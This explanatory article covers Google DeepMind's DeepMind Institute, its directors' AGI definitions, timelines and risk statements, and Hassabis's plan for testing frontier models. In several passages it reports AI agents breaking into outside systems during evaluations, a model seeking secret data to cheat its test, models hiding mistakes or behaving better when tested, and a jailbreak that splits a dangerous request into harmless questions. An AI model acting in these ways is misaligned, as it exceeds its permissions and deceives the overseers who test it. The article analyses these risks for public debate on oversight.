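# The DeepMind Institute: Google DeepMind's platform for debating AGI and its consequences

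## What the DeepMind Institute is and how it publishes

The DeepMind Institute publishes essays online about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match the human mind at everything it does. Most earlier systems did one thing, such as play Go. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, launched the institute on 16 September 2026 with an introductory essay and four others, on subjects from the inner workings of AI models to tax and welfare policy to the idea of utopia. The founders want to make complex academic research accessible to the public and to show how widely researchers' views differ, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), a report for the news site Axios.

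All the public can see of the DeepMind Institute is a website on a subdomain of deepmind.com. The site uses Google's privacy notice and terms of use.

### The directors, and a change at the top of the lab

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with general intelligence as the stated goal. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Hassabis and Legg are now two of the institute's three directors. Legg is the lab's chief AGI scientist, while Hassabis chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The third director, James Manyika, works outside the lab as Google's president of research, labs, technology and society.

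Legg is also the managing editor. At most publications, the managing editor commissions pieces, schedules them and sees them through editing. It is unclear how Legg splits this work with the other two directors, or whether he could reject a piece one of them had written. This has some practical importance because at least three of the institute's first nine pieces list a director as an author.

Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive until 5 August 2026, when Alphabet reorganised the lab six weeks before the institute opened. He took up his two present titles, and Koray Kavukcuoglu became the lab's senior vice president, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. Kavukcuoglu had previously been chief technology officer and chief AI architect, as Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) reports. He now runs daily operations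 and the development of Gemini without Hassabis's former title of CEO, and reports directly to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to 杨's *DeepMind 重组* (2026), a short item on the Chinese site DoNews. Hassabis turned to AGI strategy and scientific applications, and he still heads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

Accounts of the reason for the restructuring differ. Nolan (2026), in Fortune's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that it followed model delays and several prominent departures. Pichai presented it as a way to speed up work on AGI, when Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users. Both accounts may be right. None of the institute's directors now runs the lab day to day, and the person in charge of Gemini is not one of them. An essay on the site, even one by Hassabis, therefore does not commit the people who build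 Google's models to anything.

### Signed essays and a disclaimer

Everything on the site carries its authors' names, photographs and job titles. Contributors come from Google DeepMind, the rest of Google and the wider research community. The directors write in the launch essay that these people "will not always agree, and they will likely change their minds" as evidence comes in. They say they started the institute because society needs wide "discussion and debate" before it can reach a consensus on how to respond to AGI. So far, though, the authors have mostly written about separate subjects, and none of the nine titles indicates a reply to another essay.

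Manyika also told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody will use the technology. Legg told Curi that scientists in China, Japan and the United States are one community advancing the same field.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the DeepMind Institute home page describes the institute as a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started. It describes the essays as "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' own ideas and research, not "Google's official view". The banner at the top of the page, however, uses the lab's reputation to promote them: "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field."

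This arrangement lets an employee argue for a rule that Google has not adopted, or describe a danger in the company's own products, without readers having to treat the argument as a corporate announcement. But readers also cannot hold Google to any of it. It is fair to ask how much distance a disclaimer can put between a company and a publisher it owns, and the answer bears on the institute's independence.

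The home page has nothing on who funds the institute, how many people work for it, how Legg selects pieces, or whether anyone outside Google reads them before publication. Its "About" link leads to the launch essay. Curi, who interviewed two of the three directors, doesn't report any of this either. Google's backing is easy to infer, since the site is Google's and the directors are its executives, but neither source gives a sum or indicates whether outside authors are paid. An academic journal would normally explain its peer review, in which independent experts judge a paper before publication, and many think tanks list their donors. Without such information, it seems sensible to read an essay here like a newspaper article by an expert, judging it by its argument and evidence without assuming it has passed a review.

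### The essays so far

At least nine pieces, including the launch essay, had appeared by 19 November 2026. Most of the authors whose jobs are public work for Google. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan are safety researchers at Google DeepMind. Genewein (2026), who wrote *What comes after AGI?*, is a research scientist there. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), who wrote *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, all have Google titles. Benjamin Bratton is a visiting researcher in the Paradigms of Intelligence group, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president and fellow. The clearest outsider is the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, lists his university posts as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

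| Date (2026) | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, by Legg, Manyika and Hassabis | Why AGI needs wide debate now |
| 16 September | *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan | Keeping the reasoning of AI models readable |
| 16 September | *Economic policy for AGI*, by Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas | Eleven policies for managing economic disruption |
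| 16 September | *Principles for a new utopianism*, by Cave | Which changes to society people should want from AGI |
| 16 September | *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, by Hassabis | Testing the most capable models |
| By 24 September | *The case for global benefit from AI* | Spreading the gains from AI across the world |
| By 24 September | *Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* | How AI agents behave in groups |
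| 24 September | *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, by Bratton and colleagues | AGI as a society of agents and people |
| 19 November | *What comes after AGI?*, by Genewein | Routes from AGI to superintelligence |

Hassabis had already posted his essay on the social network X. The metadata of Cave's page gives 4 September as the publication date, probably because someone uploaded the text then, twelve days before the site opened. Curi lists global access among the subjects of the first essays, but the home page showed no essay on that subject on launch day. *The case for global benefit from AI* was in the menu by 24 September.

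By November the editors had replaced the site's single list of essays with six subject categories: AI development; economics; ethics, philosophy and society; policy and governance; safety; and science and mathematics. No title in the table clearly belongs to science and mathematics, so either the table is missing pieces in that category or the editors expect to add some.

Genewein's essay looks furthest ahead. Its subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond human ability, and it begins from the idea that general intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI as one region of it. Genewein then sets out four pathways from AGI to ASI. Developers could go on scaling up models and the data they train on. They could find a new technical paradigm. They could get many agents to coordinate better. Or AI could do the research that produces more capable AI, a process known as recursive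 self-improvement. Genewein's claim is that, as these routes take shape, what lies beyond AGI is turning from a matter of philosophical speculation into one for experiments and for governance. If the routes are independent, an obstacle on one of them, a shortage of training data for instance, might slow the passage to superintelligence without closing it. That would make ASI harder to prevent, and also harder to forecast from any single trend. (The abbreviation is a trap for readers of the site: the artificial symbiotic intelligence of Bratton and colleagues has the same initials and is a different idea.)

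### Models, agents and chains of thought

The term *frontier model* recurs throughout the essays and means one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies in September may no longer qualify by spring, so whoever writes a rule for frontier models has to decide how to keep the set of covered models up to date.

An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, it may search the code, change a few lines, run the tests and try another fix if they fail, all before the programmer looks at the result. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to its user, whereas an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has seen it.

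*Chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Writing the steps helps the model reason, because each step becomes part of the text from which it produces the next. Models mostly write these steps in ordinary language, so people and monitoring software can read them. Shah and Dragan's essay is about the chance this gives to spot scheming or deception while the model is still working, and how to preserve that chance.

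### What the directors mean by AGI

Constantin reports that the directors define AGI in the launch essay as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition excludes bodily skills, such as carrying a tray through a crowd, but a system that lacks even one cognitive capability doesn't qualify. The directors accept that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expect those gaps to close soon. Legg told the Financial Times at the time of the launch that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

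Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and six colleagues had earlier proposed a more graduated scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, released in November 2023. ML Anthology's list of Legg's publications places the paper at the 2024 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They sorted AI systems by the breadth of tasks they cover and how well they perform them. A general system is "emerging" if it does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "competent" when it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, as "emerging", and they thought "competent" came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

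The two approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same machine. To reach a level in the 2023 scheme, a system has to perform at that standard on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues could therefore call a model a competent AGI if it wrote software better than nearly any programmer and matched skilled adults at most other mental work, even if it could not reliably count the chairs in a photograph. Under the launch essay's definition, that model would not be AGI until it could count them reliably.

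Legg offered another scale in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast (11 December 2025). According to The Decoder's summary, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

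The launch essay's definition could match either of the two lower levels on this scale. It describes something close to minimal AGI if "the human brain" means an ordinary person's brain, and full AGI if it means anything any human brain has ever managed, including Einstein's. Legg puts the two at least three years apart, so what the directors are predicting when they write "soon" depends on which they mean.

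## The directors' argument that AGI is near and risky

In the launch essay, Legg, Manyika and Hassabis base their argument on a forecast that the gaps in today's systems will "be closed soon", as Constantin quotes them. If they are right, AGI is near, and its developers must make sure that the benefits to society "far outweigh any risks". People don't yet agree on how to do that, so the directors call for a wide debate.

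The institute's agenda therefore covers how to develop AGI safely, how to govern communities of agents that work together, and how AGI will affect society, science and the economy. In their summary on the institute's home page, the directors ask for "interdisciplinary thinking" about these questions and call the need urgent.

Much depends on what "soon" means. If the gaps take thirty years to close, publishing essays is a reasonable use of some of that time, but if they take three, governments would have to absorb the debate, agree with one another and pass laws at a speed they have rarely managed. The directors also write of ensuring that "we build AGI safely", which assumes that somebody will build it, though a reader could accept everything they say about the technology and conclude that Google should stop.

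### The risks the directors name

The directors list cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns. For later, they add "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems".

An AI agent can search a program for flaws and cheaply try to exploit them one after another, thousands of times over. In December 2025, Hassabis thought that attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called the year's AI hacks "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI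 agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), though he thought current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage. Brad Smith of Microsoft called 2026 "sobering" at the same summit and pushed for new laws and safety brakes on AI.

Biological misuse is harder to observe. A model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed gives the same help to a vaccine researcher and to someone trying to make a virus more contagious. Most of the relevant facts are already in libraries, but a novice usually lacks an experienced colleague to ask, and a good enough model could fill that role. Defenders are also slower here than in software, because a new vaccine takes months at best, while a company can sometimes patch a program within a day.

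Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Self-improvement could cause this without anyone intending it. Suppose a laboratory has one model do most of the work of designing and testing its successor, and the successor does the same for the next. If the first model has learned to hide its mistakes from whoever grades it, it may pass this habit to its successor, and researchers who look mainly at test scores may miss it. After a few rounds, they might depend on the models to explain their own behavior.

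### What a "non-zero" risk commits anyone to

The launch essay came from people who had already discussed catastrophe in public. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Hassabis declined to give a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. He said a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief AI readiness officer, similarly put the odds of AI wiping out the human race at "not zero", while disagreeing with Elon Musk's prediction, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

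Calling the risk of disaster "non-zero" means only that a good outcome is not certain. It leaves open how likely a disaster is, what would count as one, and by when it might happen. The chance that an asteroid will end civilisation this century is also non-zero. Hassabis's "not negligible" is the stronger part of his remark, because it means the risk is large enough to affect what people should do.

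How large is that? Suppose that a safeguard costs C, that it removes a fraction r of the risk, and that the disaster has probability p and would cost L. On a simple expected-value calculation, the safeguard is worth buying when

p × r × L > C.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year, and a delay costing $50 billion would remove a tenth of the risk. The delay is worth its cost only if the probability of disaster is above 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of $100 billion, compared with $1 billion at 0.01 per cent. Two executives with these two estimates could both call the risk "non-zero" and have to make opposite decisions.

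Extinction would be far worse than the loss of a year's output. If L is a thousand times larger, the break-even probability drops to one in 200,000, and almost any probability that a person would sincerely call "non-zero" seems to justify the delay. Some people accept that result. Others take it as a sign that the method fails when probabilities are tiny and unmeasurable and the stakes are enormous, since the same calculation would justify spending heavily on any number of far-fetched dangers.

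Others have given figures. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Musk said 20 per cent in early 2025, and that September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. At the extremes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe out humanity than AI is. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed more than 2,700 researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe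 loss of human power.

These figures measure different things. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a dictatorship that everyone survives, and only Hinton's estimate has a deadline. Nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate any of them. They are mostly useful for showing what each person ought to support. At 25 per cent, or even at 5, the delay in the example is justified many times over.

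### The directors' timelines

Hassabis has brought his forecast for AGI forward several times within a year.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Years it points to |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
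| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Axios reported the December forecast. Hassabis made the January one at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he also called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50 per cent (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). The April, June and October forecasts appear in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 about his latest interview, with the Wall Street Journal. Hassabis also told the investor Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI within five years, according to a transcript in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*.

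Between December and October, the early end of Hassabis's range moved forward about two years, from 2030 to 2028, and the late end moved forward six. So the main change is that he has dropped the slow scenario, in which AGI takes until the mid-2030s.

He had earlier given reasons for expecting a slower path. In December he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go. At Davos he listed what was missing: learning from a handful of examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Developers can extrapolate the growth of computing power fairly well from one year to the next, but they have no similar trend line for new ideas. If AGI still needs even one breakthrough, a forecast of two to three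 years includes a guess about when somebody will have it.

澎湃新闻 cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-discovery company, as one reason for the new forecast. In a February technical report, the company said its platform was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how a protein binds a small molecule such as a drug. It raised $2.1 billion in May and plans to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. This is good news for medicine but weak evidence about AGI, because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a great success years ago and could do nothing else.

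At Davos Hassabis also said that by AGI he meant "all" human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. That is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which Legg forecast in December 2025 for roughly 2031 to 2034. Hassabis's forecast at the time fitted that well, but his October forecast puts full AGI at about the date Legg had given for minimal AGI. Legg may have changed his forecast too, but if he has not, two of the institute's three directors disagree by several years about when full AGI will arrive.

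### Whether AGI is already here

Legg thinks it premature to declare AGI achieved, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees. Much of the dispute is over the definition of AGI. Under the directors' definition, a single persistent basic failure shows that AGI has not arrived. Someone who requires only that a machine do a great deal of valuable work can reasonably say that it has. Both men also have an interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, and Legg's employer would face harder questions about control if it announced that it had built AGI.

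LeCun thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however far companies scale them up, and his objection does not depend on how AGI is defined. He argued at Davos that they have done well "because language is easy". A model can pass the bar exam and still have no *world model*, meaning an internal picture of cause and effect that lets it predict the results of its actions, as people do when they plan. LeCun has founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, to build AI that learns world models from video, so he stands to gain if he is right.

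Hassabis and LeCun already disagreed about how much had to change, although Kahn describes them as allies in this argument. Hassabis expected to add one or two inventions to existing methods, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach. LeCun's main examples of failure were the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. These examples are becoming less convincing, because general-purpose models have since begun to control robots with some success. If such models came to handle unfamiliar physical tasks reliably, without a separate system for predicting consequences, that would seriously undermine his argument.

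Amodei said at the same meeting that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in multiple fields within two. His deadline for software falls in January 2027. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which is much more than most people expected, but it falls short of his prediction because the laboratories still employ people to direct it. Sam Altman of OpenAI has gone further than Amodei and said that the world is already slipping past AGI towards superintelligence.

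Hassabis has suggested a test of his own, which he calls the Einstein Test. Kanchwala uses the same name in *'It's Soon'*. The idea is to train a model only on what physicists knew by about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test fits his point at Davos that inventing an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems in mathematics, but people had posed them. The test would be hard to run fairly, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a frontier model, so a failure might reflect a lack of data. Nearly every human would also fail it, so it would be a poor test for minimal AGI, as opposed to full AGI.

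### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Recursive self-improvement connects the directors' forecast to their gravest risk. If AI makes AI research much faster, AGI could arrive earlier than any forecast based on past trends, and the models would be changing fastest when people most needed time to check them. Investors also have an interest in self-improvement. Constantin notes that in August a DeepMind executive linked AI spending to self-improving machines.

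In October 2026, the best evidence from inside the lab pointed the other way. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the lab's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

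Simple arithmetic helps explain how AI could write most of the code and leave the pace unchanged. If producing a new model takes 100 days, 30 of them spent coding, then making the coding ten times faster reduces those 30 days to 3 and the total to 73. Even instant coding would leave 70 days, because researchers have to wait for training runs and experiments to finish. In April, Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

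Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. He runs the development of Gemini, so he is well placed to know. He and the October report can both be right. Progress may be getting harder with each generation, and AI's help could be keeping the index at its old rate. Or the change may have come in the weeks between the two statements. He may also have been using the term loosely to mean any use of AI in building AI, which the lab had been doing for years.

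Google DeepMind could clear up much of this by publishing the index over time alongside the computing power and staff behind each model. If capability rose faster than those inputs could explain, AI would be the likely reason. A sharp fall in the 88 per cent would suggest that people were becoming less involved, which is relevant to loss of control even if the pace of progress never changed. For now, the October figures support "near" only in the sense that models are steadily reaching new levels of capability, and they give little support to the idea that a runaway process is already under way.

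### The case that the directors are too calm, and the case that they are too alarmed

On 14 September, two days before the institute opened, Bilal Chughtai, a researcher who had left Google DeepMind, warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) describes this as one of a series of such warnings, coming after remarks by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had alarmed the public. The warnings deserve some weight because they come from people who have worked on the systems, and Chughtai no longer has a job at the lab to protect, though his resignation doesn't prove that he is right.

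Critics who find the directors too calm can draw most of their case from the directors' own statements. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, and he and his colleagues regard loss of control as a real possibility. But he told the Wall Street Journal in October that lawmakers who rush to regulate the technology before they understand it will almost inevitably do it wrongly, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. On this view, if lawmakers need more than three years to understand the technology, the rules will have to wait until after he expects AGI to exist. A debate aimed at consensus has the same weakness, because a company can keep training larger models while people disagree.

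Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis called for an American-led watchdog with the power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grow. Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls, and that Amodei's call to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". So both men accept that developers may have to slow down, but they disagree with Chughtai about whether the evidence already calls for it. That depends on how much warning a dangerous system would give. Waiting for signs is sensible if trouble grows gradually, through hacks and failed tests that people can see. But if a capable system could hide the signs until it was hard to stop, the chance to act might have passed by the time the evidence was good enough.

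LeCun's argument, by contrast, implies that the directors are worrying too early. A system that cannot foresee the results of its actions would be bad at scheming, and if language models are a dead end, nobody is about to lose control of a superintelligence built from them. The lab's steady index fits this view better than Chughtai's. LeCun's argument is a weaker response to the directors' worries about cyberattack and biological misuse, because neither needs AGI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used abilities models already had.

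Delaying AGI would also delay its medical benefits. Hassabis expects the public to feel the benefits of AI first in their health, and he told Stanford's business school in June that the overall change from AI would be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast. If he is even partly right, a delay would mean that some people die of diseases that an earlier AGI would have helped to cure. Those deaths belong in C, the cost of the safeguard, and including them might make a delay that looked cheap at $50 billion look much more expensive.

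## Hassabis's proposal for testing frontier models

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a permanent body to look for signs that an AI system is dangerous. He published the essay on 14 July 2026, and the institute republished it two months later. By July he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, Axios reported, and he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

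### From voluntary tests to a condition of sale

Hassabis would model the new standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. AI companies would likewise pay most of the new body's costs. It would need a great deal of computing power and staff whom the labs would also like to hire. Hassabis told Axios that independent members, such as Turing Award winners, should make up a majority of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

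The body would first set thresholds on a group of benchmarks to decide which models to cover. Any model above them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer had published its weights (the learned numbers needed to run it). Models below the thresholds would be exempt, for the sake of startups and universities.

Labs would then voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure each model's capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is at stake. They would also check whether agents try to deceive people or bypass their own safeguards, and whether the model writes its reasoning in a form people can read, the subject of Shah and Dragan's essay. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every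 quarter and retiring those that have become too easy.

Hassabis intends this voluntary stage to be temporary. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", he writes, formalisation "could quickly follow", and frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. He gives no date and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires those who deal with the public to join it, and the AI body would have no comparable power until Congress passed a similar law.

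### What would happen to a model that failed

Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron and plans to release it on 31 March. Heron scores above the thresholds, so the company gives the testers access on 1 March. In the first week, they put Heron in a sealed copy of an office network and count the flaws it can exploit. In the second week, they give it a programming job that it cannot finish honestly, leave the answer key within reach, and see whether it cheats and whether it admits to cheating. Heron does well enough on both tests, but it fails when a biologist splits one dangerous request into twenty harmless-looking questions and it answers them all.

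At the voluntary stage, the company can retrain Heron, or add a filter that catches such sequences, and resubmit it. It can also release Heron on 31 March as planned. Hassabis lists no penalty for this, so the company would risk only embarrassment and any government response to the result. At the compulsory stage, the company could not sell Heron in the United States until it passed. It could still offer Heron in countries without a similar rule, and its own engineers could keep using it. Hassabis does not say how long a retest would take or whether a company could appeal.

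Hassabis expects labs to work with the body on critical faults found after release. Suppose Heron passes in April, and in June a user finds a way round the new filter. Fixing the fault is feasible if Heron runs only on the company's servers. If the company has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that nobody can recall or repair, so testing before release matters far more for an open model.

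### Why the body needs tests of its own

The labs would help write the first tests, since they know the models best. Hassabis wants the body to later write *held-out* evaluations, whose contents the labs never see. This is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns to do well on particular questions without acquiring the general ability or caution they are supposed to measure.

Suppose that Heron refuses 70 per cent of dangerous requests it has never met before, and that the pass mark is 80. If half of the requests in the test have leaked into its training, and it has learned to refuse every one of those, its score is

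0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 85%.

Heron passes, but it will answer three in ten of the new dangerous requests it gets from the public. On a held-out test, it would score about 70 and fail. This can happen even if the company doesn't cheat, because people post test questions online, where developers collect training data, and engineers fix the failures they have seen.

Keeping a test secret is difficult. If the testers send their questions to a model on the company's servers, the company can read them in its logs, so the testing body would need its own computers and a copy of the weights, or some technical guarantee that nobody could read the questions. Each failed attempt also reveals something about the test, so by Heron's third try its developers would have a fair idea of what the biology test contained. The model may also try to get the answers itself. OpenAI said that the system behind the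 Hugging Face break-in had found ways to reach secret information that would help it cheat on its evaluation, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

Keeping a test secret also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot check it for mistakes and a company that fails has to take the result on trust. Hassabis also wants an "ecosystem" of third-party auditors, who could partly solve these problems by reviewing the questions in confidence.

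### What a test before release cannot catch

The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a check at release would not have stopped it. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic also reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own.

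A lab can also use a new model in its own research for months before selling it. Recursive self-improvement would happen during this internal use, where the testers would not see it. Hassabis's plan puts the review before a release, so a company that expected its best model to fail could keep it in-house and never submit it. This is a serious gap, because Hassabis lists control of self-improving systems among his reasons for the plan.

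Even for a model that does go on sale, testers learn only what they can get out of it in the time they have. Users will later connect it to new tools, give it more computing power, and run thousands of copies together. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave better than it does elsewhere. The planned tests for deception are meant to catch this, but a pass would be weak evidence if the model were good enough at deceiving.

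### What the US and UK governments already do

Two government institutes, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, already test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Both began as "safety institutes" around the time of Britain's AI summit in November 2023, without the power to forbid a release, and took their present names in 2025. In late 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. They write tests of their own, and their public funding avoids one of the main worries about Hassabis's proposed body.

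PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Trump added a voluntary review for "covered frontier models" by executive order on 2 June 2026. Seventeen months earlier, he had revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. According to the blogger Goryachev, the new scheme was final by early August and provided for testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev listed Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. The first stage of Hassabis's plan therefore largely exists, including the 30-day period. His plan would add industry funding, an independent board, the compulsory stage, and the power to coordinate a slowdown.

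The US government has also shown that it can block a model without such a body. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". It is good evidence for his plan, because it suggests that the government may improvise bans if there are no agreed tests.

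In September, the White House obtained a looser agreement than Hassabis had asked for. On the 29th, Pichai and leaders of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. Unlike a release test, these controls would cover what happens inside the lab. But the auditor would assess each company's controls rather than put every frontier model through a common test, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

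### Objections to the plan

It is unclear whether the body could be strict with companies that would pay for it, help write its first tests and compete with it for the same experts. FINRA's history gives some reason for concern. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his Ponzi scheme, which he ran through an advisory business that FINRA said lay outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that looked only at releases could similarly miss problems inside a lab.

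Amodei prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would not depend on the companies for its budget, but regulatory capture would still be possible. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other. Hassabis can reply that his body would have an independent majority, federal oversight and eventually secret tests, and that industry can pay for more computing power than legislators may be willing to fund. The best evidence either way would be how his body behaved, especially whether it ever failed a model from one of its largest funders and published the result.

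Critics also accuse leading labs of a different kind of capture, wanting rules that keep out their rivals. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing would draw this accusation, and the charge applies equally to Google. The exemption for weaker models answers much of it, since a rival would face the tests only after it had caught up.

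Voluntary testing is also weak because the developers most likely to fail have the least reason to take part. Hassabis argues that a test has to work before it becomes compulsory, since a bad one would hold up safe models and certify dangerous ones. That is a sensible reason for a trial period, but one without an end date can become permanent, particularly when the companies being tested and the administration are both comfortable with it. A legal deadline would meet most of this objection. After it, either the tests would become compulsory or officials would have to explain publicly why the tests were not ready.

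Thirty days is short for some tests. Testers can run automated cyberattacks within days, but finding out whether a model helps novices in a real laboratory can take months. The proposal also specifies "up to" 30 days, so a company could comply by submitting its model three days before release. A longer window would be costly for companies that release a new model every few months. Testing unfinished versions during training would ease the problem without delaying releases, if labs gave testers access that early.

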